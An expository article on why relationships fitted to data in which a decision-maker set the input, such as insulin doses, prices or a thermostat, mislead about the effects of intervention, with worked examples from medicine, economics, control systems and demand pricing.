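# Proxy variables that decision-makers control: why fitted relationships fail under intervention, and when they can be trusted

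## What changes when a decision-maker sets a model's input?

A predictive model estimates an outcome from a set of inputs. In many datasets, someone chose the value of at least one input, such as a shop's prices, a patient's dose, or a firm's advertising budget. People usually base these choices on what they know about the case, and much of that knowledge also helps predict the outcome. A relationship fitted to the records therefore mixes the effect of the chosen quantity with the reasons for choosing it. It can forecast well and still be wrong about whether increasing the quantity would raise or lower the outcome.

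Intensive care staff give insulin to lower blood glucose, and they base the dose on the patient's glucose reading. *Real-world characterization of blood glucose control and insulin use* (Baker, Maley and colleagues, 2020) examined 19,694 admissions to the intensive care units of a Boston teaching hospital between 2008 and 2012. The hospital aimed to keep glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL. Above 180, staff injected short-acting insulin on a sliding scale, in which the dose goes up in steps as the reading passes thresholds such as 200, 250 and 300, though physicians could depart from the scale. The average dose was about 4.7 units at a reading of 200 and about 10.8 units at 400. In such records, the patients who got the most insulin will therefore have the highest readings, even though insulin lowers glucose.

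Those readings were taken before the dose, but the pattern can persist in later readings because high glucose tends to stay high for a while. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured this in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a software version of a commercial pump controller set each virtual patient's insulin. While the controller followed its own rule, more background insulin went with higher glucose later on (a correlation of 0.45 and a slope of +65.5 mg/dL per unit). When they changed the insulin plan but kept the patient, history and meals the same, more insulin went with lower glucose (a correlation of −0.93 and a slope of −11.5 mg/dL per unit). The wrong sign also appears in models of real hospital records, such as the generative model that Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) tested in *FlatASCEND*.

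Randomised trials on real patients confirm that more insulin lowers glucose. In *Moderate glucose control results in less negative nitrogen balances*, patients on the tighter regimen received a median of 82 units of insulin a day against 37, and their glucose averaged 125 mg/dL against 200. In *Intensive insulin treatment improves forearm blood flow in critically ill patients*, the intensive group began with slightly higher glucose than the comparison group. Two hours later, after staff had more than doubled its infusion rate, its glucose was clearly lower. The trials assigned the regimen at random, and staff still adjusted the dose within it, but the direction of the effect is hardly in dispute.

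### Seeing and setting

The *operator* is the person, institution or algorithm that set the variable in the training data. In the examples here, it is the intensive care team or, in the simulation, the pump controller. The operator's *policy* is the rule, written or habitual, that it uses to choose a setting from what it knows. The Boston policy is the sliding scale plus the physicians' discretion. The *controlled input*, X, is the model input whose value the operator sets (the insulin dose), and the *outcome*, Y, is what the model predicts (glucose some hours later). A *confounder*, U, is a common cause of X and Y. Glucose at the time of dosing is a confounder because it affects both the dose and the later reading.

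E[Y | X=x] is the average outcome among the cases in which X was x. E[Y | do(X=x)] is the average outcome that would follow if somebody set X to x in every case, whatever determined it before. This is called an *intervention*, and the do notation for it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) repeats the wording of Pearl and his co-authors, in which the first average is about "finding" X at x and the second is about fixing it there. The summary illustrates the difference with a barometer. A low needle is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not affect the weather.

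The averages differ when X and Y share a common cause that is not held fixed, as *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines X and Y as confounded when the effect of setting X does not match the corresponding conditional probability. The medical term for confounding that arises because treatment goes to those who need it is *confounding by indication*. *TWICE* (2026), which describes a forecasting model for intensive care, gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors start them when a patient's pressure is low and not recovering, so a model trained on the records may predict lower pressure when someone adds the drug to its input.

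A causal graph shows where the trouble comes from. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The insulin case needs three arrows:

- from the confounder to the controlled input (high glucose leads staff to give more insulin);
- from the confounder to the outcome (high glucose now makes high glucose later more likely);
- from the controlled input to the outcome (insulin lowers glucose).

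Prices and advertising budgets have the same graph with different labels. The policy is the arrow from the confounder U to the input X. An intervention deletes that arrow and leaves the other two unchanged, which *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) describes as surgery on the model. Before the intervention, X and Y are connected both by the direct arrow and by the path through U, and E[Y | X=x] reflects both. Afterwards, only the direct arrow connects them. This assumes that the other arrows stay the same, which can fail, but without some such assumption we could learn nothing about a new action from past records.

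Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients have glucose above 180 mg/dL. Half of them are above 250, and staff give insulin mostly to that half.

| Glucose at the start | Insulin | Patients | Still above 180 four hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 250 | Yes | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Above 250 | No | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| 181 to 250 | Yes | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| 181 to 250 | No | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All patients | Yes | 500 | 250 (50%) |
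| All patients | No | 500 | 170 (34%) |

Patients given insulin do worse overall (50% against 34% in the bottom two rows) but better within each starting level. Suppose the ward gives insulin to all 1,000 patients, and assume that starting glucose was the only thing the staff had reacted to. Of the 500 patients who start above 250, 60% end high, which makes 300. Of the other 500, 10% end high, which makes 50. The total is 350, or 35%. If no one gets insulin, the total is 450 plus 100, or 55%. In the records, then, insulin is associated with a result 16 points worse, but giving it to everyone rather than no one makes the result 20 points better.

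The whole discrepancy sits in one factor, which *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) isolates. Written as averages, the two quantities are:

E[Y | X=x] = Σ_u P(u) · [P(x | u) / P(x)] · E[Y | x, u]

E[Y | do(X=x)] = Σ_u P(u) · E[Y | x, u]

The factor P(x | u) / P(x) compares how often the operator chose x in cases of type u with how often the operator chose x overall. In the table, 80% of patients with starting glucose above 250 got insulin, compared with 50% of all patients, so their factor is 1.6. Only 20% of the other patients got insulin, so their factor is 0.4. The average over patients who got insulin therefore weights those above 250 at 1.6 times their share of all patients, and the rest at 0.4 times theirs. If staff had ignored starting glucose, both factors would be 1 and the two averages would be equal. The second formula is usable here only because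 the table lists starting glucose and nothing else affected the dose. It is harder to tell whether real records allow this adjustment.

### What "spurious" means

Writers on causation often call an association like the 16-point gap *spurious*, which makes it sound like a fluke or an error. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the word when a doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. The two treatments work equally well, but patients who get the expensive one have worse health afterwards. This correlation would appear again in a larger or fresh sample of the same doctor's patients. It is spurious only in the sense that it comes from the doctor's policy and not from any effect of the treatment.

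Relying on the insulin entry improves a model's forecasts as long as the ward's policy stays the same. Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance a feature and not a bug. A nurse who learns only that a patient in the invented ward received insulin should expect a 50% chance of high glucose four hours later. But if the ward begins to give insulin to everybody, 35% of patients will have high glucose four hours later, and a model fitted to the old records will still predict 50%.

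Predicting Y after observing X can give a very different answer from predicting Y after setting X. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* works through the most extreme case, in which X and Y are both copies of U and X has no effect on Y. Suppose U is present in one case in ten. Y is then certain to be present whenever X is found to be present, but if someone switches X on, Y is still present only one time in ten. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the difference has in principle no upper limit, even when the intervention is very small. Without assumptions about the causal structure, even a strong correlation therefore gives no information about the size of the effect.

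### Three things people call a proxy

People use "proxy" for at least three different roles a variable can play, which makes these discussions harder than they need to be. Insulin records include variables in all three roles.

A controlled input can be a proxy for the operator's private information. In the Boston data, patients with readings between 150 and 200 mg/dL received from 0 to 16 units of insulin. Baker and colleagues suggest that some of this spread may be appropriate, since severity of illness and organ dysfunction affect how much insulin a patient needs, and they note that the data lack any estimate of insulin resistance. To the extent that doctors were responding to such factors, the dose carries information about the patient that no other column contains. This makes the dose valuable for prediction but makes its fitted coefficient unsafe as a guide to dosing.

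A *marker* is a measured variable that people use in place of the outcome that matters. Glucose was the outcome in everything above, but the point of controlling it is to keep patients alive, so when survival is the outcome, glucose is a marker. *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients* (Treggiari, Karir and colleagues, 2008) covers 10,456 patients at a Seattle trauma centre that introduced progressively tighter glucose targets. The share of patients on an insulin infusion rose from 9% to 43%, and average morning glucose fell from 144 to 129 mg/dL. Before the change, each extra mg/dL of mean glucose had gone with about 0.8% higher odds of death in hospital. If that relationship had held when the hospital lowered glucose, the odds of death should have dropped by roughly a tenth. Instead, the adjusted odds were 15% higher than before, with a 95% interval from 2% lower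 to 35% higher. This before-and-after comparison does not settle what tight control does, because the hospital brought in other critical-care protocols in the same years, but it is enough to show that moving a marker does not guarantee a better outcome.

A *confounder proxy* is a recorded, imperfect measurement of a confounder that is missing from the dataset. For example, the Boston database has no field for diabetes, which affects how patients respond to insulin and which the hospital's doctors could consider when choosing a dose. Baker and colleagues therefore searched the physicians' notes for phrases such as "insulin dependent" to flag diabetic patients. Such a flag can help correct the distortion caused by the operator's private information, but it misses some diabetics. Average doses for flagged and unflagged patients were almost identical, and Baker and colleagues warn that the missed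 cases may have made the difference look smaller than it was.

The same variable can have different roles, depending on who set which variables and what someone now wants to know. Glucose is a confounder when measured at the time of dosing, an outcome when measured four hours later, and a marker in a study of mortality.

### Forecasting and deciding

*Use and Abuse of Regression* (Box, 1966) distinguishes two purposes for fitting an equation. One is to predict the outcome from passive observation, assuming the system that produced the data keeps running undisturbed. The other is to learn how deliberate changes in the inputs would alter the outcome, in order to improve it. In Box's example, a chemical process sometimes froths because of an unmeasured impurity that also lowers the yield, and operators raise the pressure to suppress the froth. High pressure then goes with low yield in the plant's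 records, and a manager can forecast yield from pressure as long as the operators keep to this habit. Lowering the pressure to raise the yield would be a mistake, because the impurity would still be there. Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, again warned that a regression useful for prediction may be "totally misleading" about causes.

In later notation, forecasting under the old policy requires E[Y | X=x], while choosing a new action requires E[Y | do(X=x)]. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) contrasts the "idle" system, which generated the data, with the same system under a specified intervention, which the decision-maker cares about but has not observed. According to MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, Box held that to find out what interference does to a system, one has to interfere with it. That is a sound default, though a little too strict, since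 some assumptions allow a conclusion from records alone.

Forecasting and dosing also need different tests. To test forecasting, Namazi and Shakeri used records from four clinical trials and measured how often glucose models warned of low glucose at least 15 minutes ahead, with a target of two false alarms per patient per day. The models caught 67.6% of ordinary episodes but only 49.5% of those that began within half an hour of an insulin injection. An alarm with that weakness could still be useful to a patient. To test dosing, they used the simulator to change the insulin plan. When background insulin changed, six of the seven models tested got the direction of the glucose change right in fewer than 10% of cases, and the seventh was built in a way that prevented it from responding to insulin at all. The models did better with single added doses, but a simple autoregressive model that got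 the direction right 86% of the time still picked the simulator's best dose in only 6% of episodes. The exact figures deserve some caution because the simulator's scoring stops after four hours and may favour large doses.

The usual check on a predictive model, measuring its error on held-out records, would not have revealed any of this. The same operator produced those records under the same policy, so a model that mixes the effect of the input with the operator's reasons for setting it will score well on them because it includes both.

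## How do an operator's own choices distort the fitted relationship?

When the relationships are linear, a short formula gives the size of the error. Suppose the outcome depends on the controlled input, the confounder and some noise, and the operator sets the input partly in response to the confounder:

Y = bX + cU + n

X = aU + e

A decision-maker wants to know the causal effect b, which is the change in Y when somebody raises X by one unit and leaves everything else alone. The confounder U has its own effect on Y, which is c. The policy a is the amount by which the operator moves X for each unit of U. Everything else that moves X, such as habit, rounding and mistakes, is e, and everything else that moves Y is n. To keep the algebra short, every variable is a deviation from its average, and U, e and n are independent of one another.

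An analyst who has records of X and Y, but not of U, fits a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Substituting the first equation turns the covariance into b·var(X) + c·cov(X, U), since n has nothing to do with X. From the second equation, cov(X, U) = a·var(U) and var(X) = a²·var(U) + var(e). Dividing through gives

slope = b + c · a·var(U) / (a²·var(U) + var(e))

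Everything after b is bias. The fraction is the slope the analyst would get by regressing U on X, which is how much extra U to expect when X turns out to be one unit higher. Multiplying by c converts that extra U into extra Y.

### A shop that charges more when demand is high

As a hypothetical example, a shop reviews the price of one product every week. X is the price in dollars above its usual level, Y is weekly sales in hundreds of units above their usual level, and U is the strength of demand, which the manager can judge from the calendar and the weather. Each extra dollar reduces weekly sales by 200 units (b = −2). One unit of extra demand adds 600 sales at any given price (c = 6), and the manager responds by raising the price by a dollar (a = 1). Demand has a variance of 1, price changes unrelated to demand have a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 50 cents), and the remaining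 noise in sales has a variance of 1.

The variance of the price is then 1.25. When the price is one dollar above its usual level, demand is on average 1/1.25 = 0.8 units higher, which adds 4.8 to sales, so the fitted slope is −2 + 4.8 = +2.8. In the shop's records, a price one dollar higher goes with 280 more sales on average. A new owner who took this for the effect of the price and added a dollar in an ordinary week would expect to gain 280 sales but would lose 200. The fit looks reasonably good, because price alone accounts for 54% of the variance in sales (R² = 0.54).

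The bias disappears if the manager ignores demand (a = 0) or if demand does not affect sales (c = 0). Otherwise it has the same sign as a times c. Operators push the slope up if they raise the input when the outcome would be high anyway, as the manager does here and as the ward staff did with insulin. They push it down if they raise the input when the outcome would otherwise be low, as in Box's chemical plant.

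Haphazard price changes reduce the bias. If e had a variance of 2, the fitted slope would be 0, and with a variance of 5 it would be −1, only half the true effect. A weaker reaction by the manager can increase the bias. If the manager added only 50 cents to the price for each unit of demand, the slope would be worse, at +4, because each extra dollar on the price would then come with, on average, a full unit of extra demand.

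### Why held-out data do not reveal the error

Suppose the new owner starts setting prices at random, with the same average and spread as before. The table compares the mean squared error of three ways of predicting sales, under the old policy and under random prices.

| Prediction rule | Old pricing policy | Random prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope (+2.8) | 8.2 | 65.8 |
| Average sales, whatever the price | 18 | 42 |
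| True effect of price (−2) | 37 | 37 |

The fitted line's error rises eightfold to 65.8, and the line now does worse than a rule that ignores price. Demand contributes 36 of that error, because a random price carries no information about demand, and noise contributes 1. The remaining 28.8 comes from misestimating the effect of each dollar by 4.8 (4.8² × 1.25). Predicting the average also gets harder, because the manager's pricing had been reducing the swings in sales.

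The rule in the bottom row, built on the true effect of price, has the same error in both columns. On held-out weeks from the old policy, that error is more than four times the fitted line's and twice that of predicting the average. An analyst who chose among the three rules by their test scores on such weeks would reject the only one with the right sign for the effect of price.

A different test on the same two columns would not help either. Suppose a second shop's manager does not react to demand, and each extra dollar on the price causes 280 more sales, perhaps because customers take a high price as a sign of quality. Its prices have a variance of 1.25 and its sales have a noise variance of 8.2. If all the variables follow normal distributions, price and sales have the same joint distribution in both shops, with a sales variance of 18 and a covariance of 3.5. Any statistic computed from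 those columns will therefore have the same distribution in both shops, so it cannot distinguish the first shop, where raising the price reduces sales, from the second, where it increases them.

More data of the same kind only makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 100 weeks of records, the 95% interval around the slope is about 2.8 ± 0.5, and with 10,000 weeks it is about 2.8 ± 0.05. Neither interval contains the true value of −2. A larger model does no better, because with normally distributed variables, average sales at each price lie exactly on the fitted line. A neural network with price as its only input would at best reproduce that line. Extra columns can help with the decision if they record what the manager was reacting to, but more accurate forecasts do not show that they record this.

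### When good control hides the effect

Now suppose the shop has limited stock, and the manager wants to sell about the same amount every week. Each extra unit of demand adds 600 sales and each extra dollar removes 200, so the manager should raise the price by three dollars for each extra unit of demand (a = −c/b). If the manager does this without error, var(e) is zero and the slope becomes b + c/a = b − b = 0. Sales then vary only with the noise n, however much the price changes.

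An analyst would find no relationship in these records between sales and either price or demand, and would be wrong to conclude that none exists. Acting on that conclusion would be expensive. If the manager stopped adjusting the price, the variance of weekly sales would rise from 1 to 37. Even if the manager made the same 50-cent errors as before, the fitted slope of sales on price would be −0.05, while the true slope is −2.

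Economists call this situation Milton Friedman's thermostat, although Friedman used the image for a different purpose. *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) compares US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room with no thermostat and a very variable climate outside, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in the same room with a fairly good thermostat set to a slowly falling temperature. Friedman explained the task of the Fed, the US central bank, with the quantity equation MV = Py, in which the amount of money times its velocity (the rate at which people spend it) equals the price level times output. To keep prices stable, the Fed has to adjust the money supply to offset changes in velocity and output.

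Velocity rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and was back on trend by the second quarter of 2003. By Friedman's figures, the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and let it reach 7.5% a year during the fall, while inflation stayed fairly low and stable. Friedman believed that money affects prices, but somebody who looked only at money and prices would see money growth more than double with hardly any response from inflation, and might conclude that money has no effect. Some economists feared that the recent money growth would cause inflation later. Friedman told them that it had only matched the fall in velocity. The article credits a better theory of inflation for central banks' improvement and does not discuss regression.

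The economist Nick Rowe uses a driving example to warn about statistics in a blog post that Washington Monthly quotes at length. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver trying to hold a constant speed on a hilly road. The driver presses the accelerator further on the way up and eases off on the way down. If the driver is skilled and the engine strong enough, the speed never changes, so the passenger may well conclude that neither the accelerator nor the hills affect it. A less skilled driver can create a correlation with the wrong sign. Someone who underestimates hills will press harder going up, but not hard enough, so the passenger will see the car slow down as the driver presses the accelerator further.

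Henry Farrell, the political scientist who quotes Rowe there, applies the idea to election campaigns. Campaign staff respond to changing conditions, so their efforts may seem to make no difference even when the candidate would be in trouble without them. Similarly, an action that tends to go with defeat may have been the best one available in a race already going badly.

The same reasoning applies to indicators a central bank already uses, such as core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices like food and energy. In a post quoted in Consulting by RPM's *Nick Rowe on Forecasting Price Inflation*, Rowe argues that correlating core inflation with later total inflation does not test whether the bank should pay attention to it. If the bank uses all its information well, whatever it fails to prevent should be unpredictable from that information. The argument assumes that the bank forecasts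 rationally. The post quoting Rowe expresses some doubt about that assumption but accepts his basic point. oddacious' *A hand on the thermostat* similarly argues that the better the Fed does its job, the weaker the correlation between unemployment and inflation will be. If the Fed held inflation constant, nothing would correlate with it, but unemployment could still influence it.

Information Transfer Economics (2017) rejects the thermostat parable as "not a logically valid argument". Whether that is fair depends on the conclusion being drawn. The shop example shows that a zero slope can occur even when the lever has a strong effect, so an analyst cannot infer from the slope that the lever does nothing. But the slope would also be zero if the lever did nothing, so anyone who claims that money, a pedal or a campaign has an effect needs evidence other than the thermostat.

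Observing more drivers may not reveal the pedal's effect on speed. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Control and Correlation* (2022) imagines an alien looking at readouts from many cars on many roads, and argues that there would still be no correlation between gas and speed. This is right if the drivers all aim at the same speed. If some want to go faster than others, part of the variation in pedal position is unrelated to hills and plays the role of e in the formula. The correlation would then be positive, though the fitted slope would still understate the pedal's effect.

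### A controller that never observes the confounder

The manager and the driver in these examples can see the demand or the hill coming. Good control does not require this. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that senses only the outcome and keeps changing its output for as long as the outcome is off target. In the notation used here, with r for the target and k for the gain (how strongly the controller responds to an error), the system is

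rate of change of X = k(r − Y)

Y = X + U

The true effect of X on Y is therefore 1. Kennaway set the gain to 100 and the target to 0. He let the disturbance U drift randomly on a timescale of about a second, while the controller needed about a hundredth of a second to correct an error. The simulation ran for 1,000 seconds in steps of a thousandth of a second, and it produced these correlations:

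| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output X and outcome Y | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance U and outcome Y | Yes | 0.043 |
| Controller's output X and disturbance U | No, only by way of Y | −0.999 |

Correlations smaller than about 0.05 could not be distinguished from chance in these runs, because two unrelated signals that drift this slowly will often correlate by that much. So neither the disturbance nor the output correlates detectably with Y, although each is directly linked to it. The disturbance and the output correlate almost perfectly with each other, even though the disturbance affects the output only through Y.

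The value of 0.002 follows from a general result. With the target at 0, the controller makes Y proportional to the rate of change of X, and Kennaway proves that a smoothly varying, bounded quantity has zero correlation with its own rate of change in the long run. Over any period, the integral of X times its rate of change equals half the difference between the final and initial values of X². That difference stays bounded however long the run gets, so the average of the product over time goes to zero. The proof works for any gain and any pattern of disturbance, as long as X stays bounded.

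A shop manager could do the same thing without thinking about demand, by raising the price a little whenever sales are above target and lowering it a little whenever they are below. If an analyst asked which signs of demand influenced the price, the manager would truthfully say that none did, but the price would still track demand closely.

### The Faithfulness assumption

The result matters for methods of causal discovery, which try to infer from correlations alone which variables influence which. Many of these methods assume *Faithfulness*, meaning that the correlation between two variables is zero, either overall or with other variables held fixed, only if the structure of the causal graph forces it to be. Kennaway sums this up as "no causation without correlation". Under this assumption, a zero correlation is evidence that the graph has no arrow between the two variables.

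The usual defence is that a misleading zero would require effects along different paths to cancel exactly, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the shop, they cancel only if the manager's response is exactly three dollars per unit of demand. If the response were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of drawing exactly three would be zero.

Managers, however, choose their responses deliberately, and one who wants steady sales will look for the response that cancels the effect of demand and correct any departure from it. Kennaway argues more generally that because a control system is meant to hold something constant against disturbances, it destroys the correlations that these methods need. In his simulations, longer runs and different gains leave the pattern unchanged. Collecting more data therefore does not solve the problem, though it is the standard answer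 to earlier critics of Faithfulness, who argued that a weak correlation can be too small to detect. The simulated data fit a causal graph that satisfies Faithfulness, but the graph is wrong. An algorithm that relied on the correlations would connect the output to the disturbance and leave the outcome unconnected.

Kennaway also reviewed several attempts to extend causal discovery to systems with feedback, and found that each one makes an assumption that excludes control systems. When the disturbance changes too quickly for the controller to keep up, the correlations change but Faithfulness still fails, so the methods still do not work. These results concern simulated systems with simple equations, and he leaves open how much they affect the analysis of real datasets such as brain scans or gene activity.

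He does offer a test for whether a controller is at work, taken from the psychologist William Powers. An experimenter changes a disturbance that should affect the outcome. If the outcome barely moves, and something else moves in a way that would offset the disturbance, that something is probably the controller's output. For example, a candle near a room thermostat seems to cool the rest of the room, because the thermostat responds to the extra warmth by turning down the furnace. This test can distinguish a useless lever from a well-used one, which the thermostat parable alone cannot do.

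### When the analyst records the disturbance

The statistician Cosma Shalizi reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about what looks like the same problem. Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, describes a homeowner who measures the outdoor temperature each morning and sets the heating or cooling to keep the house at a chosen temperature. If U is the outdoor temperature, X the amount of cooling and y₀ the target, the equations are

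X = U − y₀ + e

Y = U − X + n

Here e is the homeowner's error in measuring the temperature and adjusting the system. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = y₀ − e + n, so the outdoor temperature drops out. Regressing indoor temperature on outdoor temperature therefore gives a slope of zero, while regressing it on cooling gives a slope of −var(e)/(var(U) + var(e)). If the standard deviation is 5 degrees for the outdoor temperature and 1 degree for the homeowner's errors, the slope on cooling is about −0.04, although the true effect is −1.

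A regression on both variables recovers the true coefficients, −1 for cooling and +1 for outdoor temperature. Among days with the same outdoor temperature, the cooling differs only because of e, which is unrelated to anything else that affects the house, so comparing those days isolates the effect of the cooling. Shalizi notes that even a naive analyst who includes every available variable in the regression will get this right, given enough data. In the shop example, a regression of sales on both price and demand gives −2 and +6. Its mean squared error is 1 both under the old policy and when the owner sets prices at random.

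The method breaks down if the homeowner makes no errors. Cooling then tracks outdoor temperature exactly, and any pair of equal and opposite coefficients fits the records equally well, including 0 and 0. Near-perfect control is almost as bad in practice. In the shop, with the manager's 50-cent errors, 100 weeks of records give the price coefficient a standard error of 0.2. With one-cent errors, the same precision would take 250,000 weeks, or about 4,800 years. Under perfect control, each level of demand comes with only one price, which statisticians call a lack of overlap.

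Rowe seems to deny that imperfect control helps at all. In the post that Washington Monthly quotes, he says that the pedal and the hill will move in perfect step, and that watching an unskilled driver does not solve the problem because the analyst would only be estimating the driver's forecast errors. The disagreement is about what "imperfect" means. If gusts of wind make the speed vary, the imperfection is in n, not in the pedal. A driver who consistently underestimates hills has the wrong a, but the pedal still moves in perfect step with the slope. Rowe is right about both of these drivers. Shalizi is right about a driver whose foot occasionally slips for reasons unrelated to the road, because the pedal then takes different positions on the same slope.

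The contrast with Kennaway's controller has a similar explanation. Shalizi does not deny that feedback violates Faithfulness (he sets the claim as a discussion exercise), but his regression does not need Faithfulness, because he takes the causal graph as given and estimates only the sizes of the effects. The regression does need a record of everything that both moved the input and affected the outcome. The homeowner reacts only to the outdoor temperature, so a record of that temperature is enough. Kennaway's controller reacts to the outcome, and therefore to every disturbance that affects it, including those that nobody measured. Kennaway acknowledges that if an analyst could measure all of U in the simulation, the identity Y = X + U would give the correct coefficients there too, but he thinks this is rarely possible in practice.

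Another of Kennaway's simulations shows how much a small gap in the records can matter. He split the disturbance into a measured part, with 90% of the variance, and an unmeasured part, with 10%. If the measured part were the whole disturbance, adding it to the controller's output would reproduce the outcome exactly, but the correlation between that sum and the outcome was only 0.132. The correlations and standard deviations he reports imply that Shalizi's regression, with the measured part included, would give a coefficient of about 0.02 on the controller's output, when the true effect is 1. Once the measured part is held fixed, almost all the remaining variation in the output is the controller's reaction to the unmeasured part, and that reaction cancels the disturbance it responds to.

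## What goes wrong with prices and advertising budgets?

Companies that set prices from data usually fit a model that predicts demand from price, then choose the price with the highest predicted profit. If a unit costs c and the model predicts demand ŷ(p) at price p, they choose the p that maximises (p − c)·ŷ(p). This two-step method is often called *predict-then-optimise*. Different people may do the two steps. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) describes a machine learning team that estimates demand and an optimisation team that uses the estimates to set prices.

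The model estimates E[Y | X=p], but the profit calculation uses this estimate as if it were E[Y | do(X=p)]. If past prices responded to demand, confounding makes the two differ. The shop in the previous section had a fitted slope with the wrong sign (+2.8), so an optimiser would always recommend the highest price allowed.

### One dataset and two best prices

The error can be much harder to spot than a slope with the wrong sign. Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, imagine two consultants, Alice and Bob, who advise a campus shop on the price of a hoodie. The shop pays $19 for each hoodie and has charged $20 on half of all days and $28 on the other half. It has so many records that sampling error is negligible. Average daily sales were 10/9 at $20 and 1/9 at $28.

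Alice assumes these averages are the demand each price would produce. At $20 the shop makes $1 per hoodie, or about $1.11 a day. At $28 it makes $9 per hoodie, or $1 a day, so she recommends $20.

Bob's model also exactly matches the share of days in the records with each combination of price and sales. But in his model, one day in 15 has unusually strong demand, and the shop charged $20 on five out of six of those days. The records therefore overstate how much the shop would sell if it charged $20 every day, and understate how much it would sell if it charged $28 every day. Bob puts average demand at 16/15 for $20 and 5/33 for $28. This gives daily profits of 16/15 dollars (about $1.07) and 15/11 dollars (about $1.36), so he recommends $28.

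As with the two shops in the previous section, the price and sales columns are not enough to determine which model is right, and therefore which price is best. Both models are even consistent with a straight-line regression that meets the usual textbook conditions, including errors that are independent of price and have constant variance. Those errors are deviations from average sales at the price the shop charged, so they contain no information about what the same customers would have done at the other price.

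Another column could settle the dispute. Suppose the shop had also recorded which days had a major home game. Scaled to 90 days, the frequencies that Bertsimas and Kallus give are:

| Kind of day | Price | Days | Hoodies sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No home game | $20 | 40 | 40 |
| No home game | $28 | 44 | 4 |
| Home game | $20 | 5 | 10 |
| Home game | $28 | 1 | 1 |
| All days | $20 | 45 | 50 |
| All days | $28 | 45 | 5 |

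Bob is right if games were the only thing that affected both price and demand. At $28 every day, the shop would sell one hoodie per 11 ordinary days and one on each game day, for a total of about 13.6 hoodies and a profit of $123. At $20 every day, it would sell 96 hoodies and make $96, so following Alice's advice would earn 22% less. The table also suggests that the shop discounted on the wrong days. On a game day it makes $9 at $28 and only $2 at $20, while on an ordinary day $20 is slightly better.

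### When a wrong demand model picks a good price

Bertsimas and Kallus do not conclude that companies should abandon predict-then-optimise. A seller needs a profitable price, and a model can find one even if it gets demand wrong. In another version of the hoodie example, with six days of invented data, the fitted model predicts a profit of $3 a day at $28, when the true figure is $1.50. But $28 is more profitable than $20 both in the model's predictions and in reality, so the seller still chooses the better price.

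Pricing mistakes often cost little because profit changes slowly near its maximum. If demand falls linearly with price, a seller whose margin over cost is a fraction f too high or too low loses f² of the maximum profit, so a 10% error in the margin loses 1%. The loss from confounding therefore depends on how far it moves the price from the most profitable one.

Bertsimas and Kallus answer it by measuring the confounding error, meaning the gap between E[Y | X=p] and E[Y | do(X=p)], as a share of the largest average demand at any price above cost. If this share is never more than γ, and true demand falls in a straight line, then the chosen price earns at least

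1 − 4γ − 4γ^(3/2) − γ²

of the maximum profit. With an error of up to 5%, this guarantees 75%. The guarantee runs out when the error reaches about 17%.

The proof shows that the seller's loss depends much more on the shape of the model's error than on its average size. If the model overstates demand by 5% of the market at every price, the chosen margin is 5% too high and the seller loses 0.25% of profit. In the worst case, the model understates demand at low prices and overstates it at high prices, with a jump in between. The same 5% error can then make the margin 50% too high and cost the seller 25% of profit.

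When sellers discount a product while advertising it, the model instead overstates demand more at low prices than at high ones. If the error never increases with price, the guarantee improves to 1 − 4γ + 4γ^(3/2) − γ², or 84% when γ is 5%. If the price and the unexplained part of demand also follow a joint normal distribution, the seller earns at least 1 − (average demand / largest demand)² of the maximum, regardless of the size of the error. A firm that has on average sold half of what it could sell at cost would earn at least 75% of the maximum.

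These results apply only to sellers who meet their conditions. The last two guarantees don't cover the manager in the previous section, who raised the price when demand was strong. The first covers such a manager only if the error is small, and the manager can't estimate its size from price and sales records. All three also assume that the seller can charge any price above cost. The campus shop could charge only two prices, and it could lose 22% of its profit even though Alice's estimates were off by only about 4% of daily demand at $20.

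In a simulation from the same work, demand is highest when the price matches a going rate that varies from one occasion to the next. The firm's past prices partly followed that rate, so it tended to charge high prices when the going rate was high, and those prices look safe in the records. Under the fitted model, the most profitable price is 4.33, with a predicted profit of about 64. If the firm charged 4.33 every time, its profit would be exactly zero. The best fixed price is 2.50, which earns 31.25.

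### Loan rates

Bertsimas and Kallus used records from an online car lender to find out how much this matters in practice. The lender quotes each approved applicant an interest rate, which acts as the price, and the applicant accepts or refuses. Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi had used the same records in *Testing the validity of a demand model* (2010). By Bertsimas and Kallus's account, the three researchers tested whether a simple logistic curve relating acceptance to the rate would produce less profitable rates than a flexible curve with no fixed shape, and concluded that the simple curve was good enough. But if the lender quoted different rates to different kinds of people, both curves are confounded in the same way, and comparing them cannot reveal it.

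Bertsimas and Kallus therefore built a test of whether a recommended rate earns as much as the best rate. The test works only if the recorded variables account for the lender's reasons for setting each rate. It estimates the profit at each possible rate, adjusting for applicants' characteristics the same way as for starting glucose in the insulin table. It then compares the profit at the recommended rate with the highest estimated profit. Repeating the calculation on resampled data indicates how large a gap could arise by chance.

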